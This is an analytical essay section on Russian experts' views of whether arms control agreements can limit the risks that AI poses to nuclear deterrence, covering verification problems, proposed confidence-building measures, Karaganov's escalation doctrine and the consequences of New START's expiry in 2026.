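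## Whether agreements can limit the risk, 2023–2026

If the effect of AI on deterrence depends on how governments use it, they could try to agree on which uses to avoid. Alexei Arbatov, a prominent arms control expert who heads the IMEMO centre where Stefanovich works, thinks they can do so only to a limited extent. In the preface to *Strategic Review 2025*, which Arbatov edited, Bogdanov and colleagues write that AI plainly does not lend itself to traditional arms control. They think governments could still discuss principles and limits for AI in nuclear command systems, to keep a conflict from escalating out of control.

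Other Russian experts suggest more modest steps, such as shared definitions, while Sergei Karaganov and his colleagues at the Higher School of Economics rely on frightening adversaries. The two groups disagree more about whether a bargain with the United States is worthwhile than about AI.

### Why software escapes arms control

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, shows what traditional arms control needs. Arbatov's *Nuclear Doctrine and Strategic Stability*, written for the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC) after the American election of November 2024, describes how the treaty worked. The two countries carried out more than 330 inspections at each other's bases and exchanged over 25,000 notifications, and a joint commission met 19 times to settle disputes. Each side also monitored the other with its own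 satellites and electronic equipment, which the treaties call national technical means. These methods suit missiles, which are large, take years to build and cannot be in two places at once.

Software is harder to verify than missiles. A programmer can copy it in seconds and install a new version the day after inspectors leave, and two identical missiles may carry different programs. Even if Russia handed over the code of its warning system, American engineers would have to establish that the system was actually running that code. With a neural network, they would also need to know how it behaves in situations that nobody has tested. An inspection that revealed enough of the code to prove Russia's good faith could also weaken its deterrent, because an enemy who understands a program can look for inputs that deceive it, as Karasev warned in 2020.

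Kozyulin comes to a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in general. In his slides of April 2026, he says states cannot ban them because of a lack of trust, the impossibility of verification, limited radio contact and electronic warfare. He does not elaborate on the last two, but if an enemy jams the link to a drone, its owner must either lose the drone or let it act alone.

He also shows how hard it would be to define what a ban covers, listing the S-400 air defence system, cruise missiles, a torpedo and the Topol-M intercontinental missile as hard cases. A ban on every weapon that guides itself after launch would cover much of Russia's nuclear arsenal, and no nuclear power would sign it. A narrower ban would have to depend on how the software chooses targets, which inspectors cannot see.

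Governments could avoid this problem by limiting the weapons that AI makes more dangerous. Stefanovich suggests they might start with a narrow category of precision weapons, such as ground-launched hypersonic missiles, and widen the limits later. This could work as a way to control AI, although he does not present it as one. Better tracking threatens mobile launchers mainly when the attacker also has fast weapons, which inspectors can count. But Stefanovich says Russia leads in deploying hypersonic weapons, so it would have to accept limits on weapons it already has in return for limits on those the United States might build.

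### What talks about nuclear command could cover

Arbatov's figures for launch on warning show why limits on AI in nuclear command might matter. Russian satellites detect a missile launch within 1.5 minutes, and ground radars confirm the attack within 10 to 15. An American land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, which would leave Russia 15 to 20 minutes after confirmation. A submarine's missile takes about 20 minutes, which would leave only 5 to 10. With so little time, Russia would be tempted to let software do more of the checking.

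The drone clause in the 2024 nuclear doctrine creates another problem for the people who assess warnings, because it requires reliable information that drones have taken off in a massive attack and crossed the border. In his RIAC article, Arbatov asks what counts as massive when Ukraine sometimes sends more than a hundred drones at once. He also asks how Russia could get reliable information, since its early-warning system does not detect drones the way it detects ballistic missiles. Software that combines reports from many air defence radars is an obvious candidate for providing it. The software would have to distinguish a large raid from the start of a much bigger war, and other governments would have good reason to ask how far Russia trusted it.

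Officials could discuss this without revealing the code. They could explain, for example, whether an officer must see signals from two kinds of sensor before a warning goes to the president. The other side could not verify the answer directly, but it could check whether exercises and responses to real false alarms contradicted it. Stefanovich similarly wants "some transparency" in the procedures for using decision-support systems, including those in early warning. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint in the same article that American calls for human control ignore how sensitive nuclear command is. He may accept openness that each state offers on its own terms and object only to demands for it.

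AI is not at the top of Arbatov's own agenda. He lists five kinds of military innovation that erode strategic stability:

- plans for precision conventional strikes on nuclear forces and their command centres;
- weapons and cyberattacks against satellites;
- intermediate-range missiles near an opponent's borders;
- bombers on permanent patrol with long-range missiles;
- preparations for limited nuclear war.

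AI could contribute to several of these, but he does not mention it in the list. Elsewhere in the article he writes that the Republican leadership in Washington intends to prioritize the speed and autonomy of command systems over human control. Bessent's account of what Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 suggests the opposite, at least as a statement of intent.

This order of priorities follows from Arbatov's narrow definition of strategic stability. He recalls that the concept arose to help negotiators of the 1991 START I treaty, because equal numbers alone no longer guaranteed safety. They needed to reduce the number of warheads on each missile and favour weapons that could survive an attack. AI has no comparable unit that negotiators could reduce, so he treats it as a subject for discussion alongside a treaty on missiles.

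### Glossaries, lists of fears and non-interference

Oleg Shakirov would begin with preparations for such talks. His November 2023 paper for the European Leadership Network makes eight recommendations to the five NPT nuclear powers. The table compares his main proposals with those of his colleagues in Moscow.

| Measure | Proposed by | Could another state check compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on hypersonic missiles | Stefanovich | Yes, with satellites and inspections |
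| Talks on the limits of AI in nuclear command | Bogdanov and colleagues | Only indirectly |
| A shared glossary | Shakirov, Stefanovich | There is no commitment to check |
| A joint list of fears | Shakirov | There is no commitment to check |
| No interference with nuclear systems | Shakirov | Only if the victim finds and traces the intrusion |
| Unilateral statements of what is acceptable | Stefanovich | Rarely |

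The five powers already have a joint glossary of nuclear terms, and Shakirov suggests adding a section on AI or on the security of command systems. Stefanovich also wants a glossary, mainly for unofficial talks between experts, and cites a lexicon of space security that the UN's disarmament research institute published in 2023. He warns that a glossary might itself become a problem. Governments could easily spend years arguing over one definition, especially if it determined which of their weapons later rules would cover. Still, Russia justified its vote at the United Nations in 2025 partly by the lack of agreed definitions of AI and human control. If that objection was serious, Moscow should welcome an attempt to write such definitions.

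Shakirov's most original proposal is "fear-mapping". Experts from each country would list every disaster they can imagine, such as a software error that starts a nuclear war, then work out how each could happen and how to prevent it. This would turn a general fear of machines starting wars into questions about which sensor might fail, who would see its output and what that person could do. The exercise could also show that two governments fear the same accident. But a candid list of fears would show an opponent where to attack, so officials would probably leave out the most useful entries.

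Soviet and American treaties forbade each country to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. Shakirov asks whether governments could extend this principle of non-interference to AI in nuclear forces by agreeing which targets are off limits to cyberattacks. Stefanovich thinks the great powers might also spare certain space systems because they depend on these systems more than anyone else does, though perhaps not during a direct conflict with each other.

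India and Pakistan's agreement not to target each other's nuclear infrastructure is an encouraging precedent. Stefanovich counted it among the few arms control measures still in effect when he wrote his PIR Center chapter in autumn 2025, a few months after the two countries had fought each other. Violations of a similar agreement on cyberattacks would be harder to identify than a missile strike on a reactor, because an intruder can stay in a computer network unnoticed for years, and the owner who finds him may not know whether he came to spy or to sabotage. Sharikov saw the same difficulty when he proposed a similar promise in 2018.

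Shakirov also wants governments to meet regularly and bring along people who build AI. This would also help within Russia, where he found that officers and civilian experts seldom overlap. He recommends borrowing risk assessment and safety audit methods from fields with more experience of them. A government could use these methods to test its own warning software without revealing the results, so this may be the easiest of his proposals to carry out.

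Stefanovich doubts that governments can agree on universal rules for new technology. He would have each state declare what it considers acceptable and what would always lead to rapid escalation, as Russia has done with its commitment not to be the first to place weapons in space. A state can make such a declaration without negotiation, but it can withdraw it just as easily. In his PIR Center chapter, he says he thinks AI is more likely to be destabilising than stabilising without proper communication between the major powers. This is plausible because an opponent who sees only that a country is buying software to analyse satellite data cannot tell whether the software is for warning of an attack or planning one.

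### Kozyulin's rules without a ban

Kozyulin's 2026 slides mostly cover conventional weapons, but his conclusions show what kind of regulation a Russian diplomatic institution finds acceptable. He says people should remain responsible for decisions throughout a weapon's life. Each state should choose the form of human control, which may be indirect, but operators must be able to stop a mission in an emergency. He prefers to discuss autonomous weapons under the UN convention on inhumane weapons and leaves open whether new law is needed.

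These conclusions are close to the Foreign Ministry's position. He recalls that in November 2023 a UN committee adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to five. Russia voted against it, and the ministry saw no grounds for a binding treaty or a moratorium.

The emergency stop is the most useful of these rules for nuclear forces. With it, a commander could cancel a mistaken warning or, in Topychkanov's account, halt Perimeter before it passed on the launch order. The rule would not help after launch, because nobody can recall the missiles.

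Kozyulin still worries, as he did in 2018, about commanders leaving more and more to AI because they are short of time. In the slides he calls this shortage strategic *Zeitnot*, a chess term. He compares the present with the years before 1914, when European general staffs were inspired by railways, the telegraph, conscription and mobilisation plans. The comparison is good in that no machine started the First World War, yet each government feared that its neighbours would mobilise faster. But those governments had days to reconsider, and a president facing submarine missiles would have only minutes.

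On one of his last slides, Kozyulin uses a Soviet children's book about Urfin Jus, a carpenter with an army of wooden soldiers, to argue that people who fear AI are really afraid of the person behind it. That is true if a government uses AI to prepare an attack, but a false alarm is different because everyone involved may want to avoid war.

He lists several expert forums on military AI, including a dialogue between Chinese and American specialists, run by Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution. He names no equivalent for Russia and the United States.

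### Security through fear

Karaganov starts from the belief that the West no longer fears nuclear war. In June 2023 he published the article "Nuclear weapons use can save humanity from global catastrophe". He wrote in Russia in Global Affairs that it drew tens of thousands of reactions, including criticism from other Russians, which he took "calmly and with a healthy dose of humour".

Trenin, Avakyants and Karaganov (2024), in *From Restraining to Deterring*, turned the argument into a programme. Sergei Avakyants, a retired admiral, heads a military institute at the Higher School of Economics, where Dmitri Trenin is research director. Their book is the public version of a report to the Russian leadership. The three object that *sderzhivanie*, the usual Russian word for deterrence, literally means restraining an opponent. They would replace it with *ustrashenie*, which means frightening him.

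To bring back this fear, they propose that Russia lower its threshold for nuclear use and climb an "escalation ladder". The steps include nuclear tests, attacks on American and NATO reconnaissance satellites, cyberattacks on Western infrastructure and conventional strikes on NATO bases. Nuclear strikes on targets in NATO countries would be a last resort. In the 2021 survey, by contrast, nearly all the experts' recommendations were for talks and restraint.

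They say little about AI and do not mention it in their summary, their nine types of deterrence or their escalation ladder, although they discuss drones and cyber, space and biological weapons. Karaganov showed slightly more interest in 2019, when he and Suslov included AI among the fields that need rules of conduct.

In the book, Trenin and colleagues express the belief that nuclear weapons can make superiority in other fields pointless, an argument that would also apply to AI. In their view, the United States spent trillions of dollars on a technological lead in the 1990s and early 2000s but won few victories with it. By the same reasoning, Russia would not have to match American software as long as Washington believed that Russia would use nuclear weapons before accepting defeat. Russia could then avoid the expensive race that some of its military theorists recommend.

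However, the argument assumes that Russia's nuclear forces will survive. Frightening an attacker does not make launchers harder to find, and it may give him a stronger motive to look for them and to strike early in a crisis.

Parts of the programme could also make accidents more likely. If Russia disabled American reconnaissance satellites, Washington would lose evidence that Russian forces were not preparing a nuclear attack, and its analysts and software would have to rely on the remaining data. Shakirov's non-interference proposal would forbid such an attack on satellites. Trenin and colleagues also want the doctrine to state that, once the president has authorised nuclear use in principle, regional headquarters and force commanders can make the specific decisions. More people, further from the leadership and probably with less information, would then depend on their own decision-support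 systems.

Even this school needs some agreements. It wants Moscow to stay in constant contact with Washington during an escalation, for instance through the nuclear risk reduction centres that the two countries set up under earlier treaties. It also wants Moscow to discuss deterrence with China, India and Pakistan. These channels are meant mainly to make threats clear, but they could also help to correct a false alarm.

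In his PIR Center chapter, Stefanovich calls one of the school's central ideas, that limited nuclear use can restore deterrence, "a terminal stage of the flawed logic". Arbatov points out that the government did not adopt the programme. The 2020 doctrine allowed a nuclear response to conventional aggression that threatened the existence of the state. Trenin and colleagues wanted to replace this condition with a threat to "strategically important national interests". The 2024 version refers to a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity. Arbatov accepts that this could lower the threshold somewhat, but he finds no endorsement of a first strike or limited nuclear war in it.

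### The exchange about "nuclear chaos"

At the Primakov Readings in Moscow on 25 June 2024, Deputy Foreign Minister Ryabkov was asked whether Russia could ensure its nuclear security in an era of competition over AI. He said it could, and that recent work on nuclear deterrence would let it do so "for decades to come", according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Moscow nuclear ready for AI era* (2024). TASS reported that he added that Russia was not ignoring events around it and was drawing conclusions from them.

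Arbatov warned at the same conference that without dialogue between Russia and the United States, the multipolar world could slide into nuclear chaos. He wanted the two countries to resume talks after the war in Ukraine, preserve New START and then agree a new treaty, the Reuters journalist Dmitry Antonov reported. China, Britain and France could join later. Ryabkov took up the phrase and called preventing nuclear chaos a common task, according to TASS's *Senior Russian diplomat calls for preventing 'nuclear chaos'*. He also thought the role of multilateral treaties should be discussed in depth. However, the reports mention no commitment to Arbatov's plan, and Moscow was still refusing to resume talks on strategic stability.

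Ryabkov's answer is weak evidence about AI, because he did not explain how the missiles would cope with it. As a deputy minister, he could hardly tell a public audience that the deterrent was in danger. His confidence also suited Russia's bargaining position, since a country that is safe for decades can wait until its opponent agrees to discuss everything at once. Karaganov and Suslov had been more cautious in 2019, when they expected Russia's newest weapons to guarantee retaliation for 10 to 15 years.

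The two men disagreed less than the exchange suggests. Arbatov also believes that the current balance rules out a successful first strike. In his RIAC article, he writes that many of the proposed American programmes would take decades, giving Russia time to respond. He worries more about what could go wrong in the meantime.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year if the United States did the same.

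The expiry removed the first step in Arbatov's plan. He had valued the treaty less for its reductions than for the stability and openness it brought, and some of that had already gone by February 2023, when Russia suspended its participation. But the treaty's legal limits had still applied, and negotiators could have built on them. Now they will probably deal with warheads before AI. Arbatov cites an estimate that the United States could bring its strategic forces to about 3,400 warheads by taking stored ones out of reserve, in no more than a year and for about $100 million. This is more than twice the old limit, although the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried. Russia could add considerably fewer.

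The end of New START also makes satellite analysis more important. Without inspections, each government has to estimate the other's forces from a distance, and AI can help it search satellite images. But software that counts mobile launchers can also help target them, so both countries have a defensible reason to improve a capability that Russian planners fear. The treaty also included a promise not to interfere with the satellites used for verification. Shakirov had hoped to extend that promise to new systems, but it lapsed with the treaty, and governments would now have to restore it first.

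Stefanovich's unilateral statements look more attractive when no treaty is available. Putin's offer was also a proposal for parallel restraint without a new agreement. But it concerned missiles and warheads, and each side could have checked at least part of it by satellite. A similar statement on AI could not be checked that way. AI also seems to have become a lower priority for officials. In October 2025 Putin named subjects for possible future talks. Stefanovich's summary of them in the PIR Center chapter includes new strategic weapons, intermediate-range missiles, attack submarines and tactical nuclear weapons, but not AI, which Gerasimov had made part of the "security equation" four years earlier.

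The end of treaty limits mattered less to Karaganov and his colleagues because they already believed that the United States does not keep its agreements. They also reject numerical parity as a measure of deterrence and blame the arms race for much of the Soviet Union's decline. Dvorkin's estimate of Russia's retaliation without treaty limits supports their view of parity. But their strategy depends on an opponent recognising a nuclear test or a missile exercise as a warning. With no inspectors and fewer notifications, the opponent is more likely to mistake either one for preparation for an attack.
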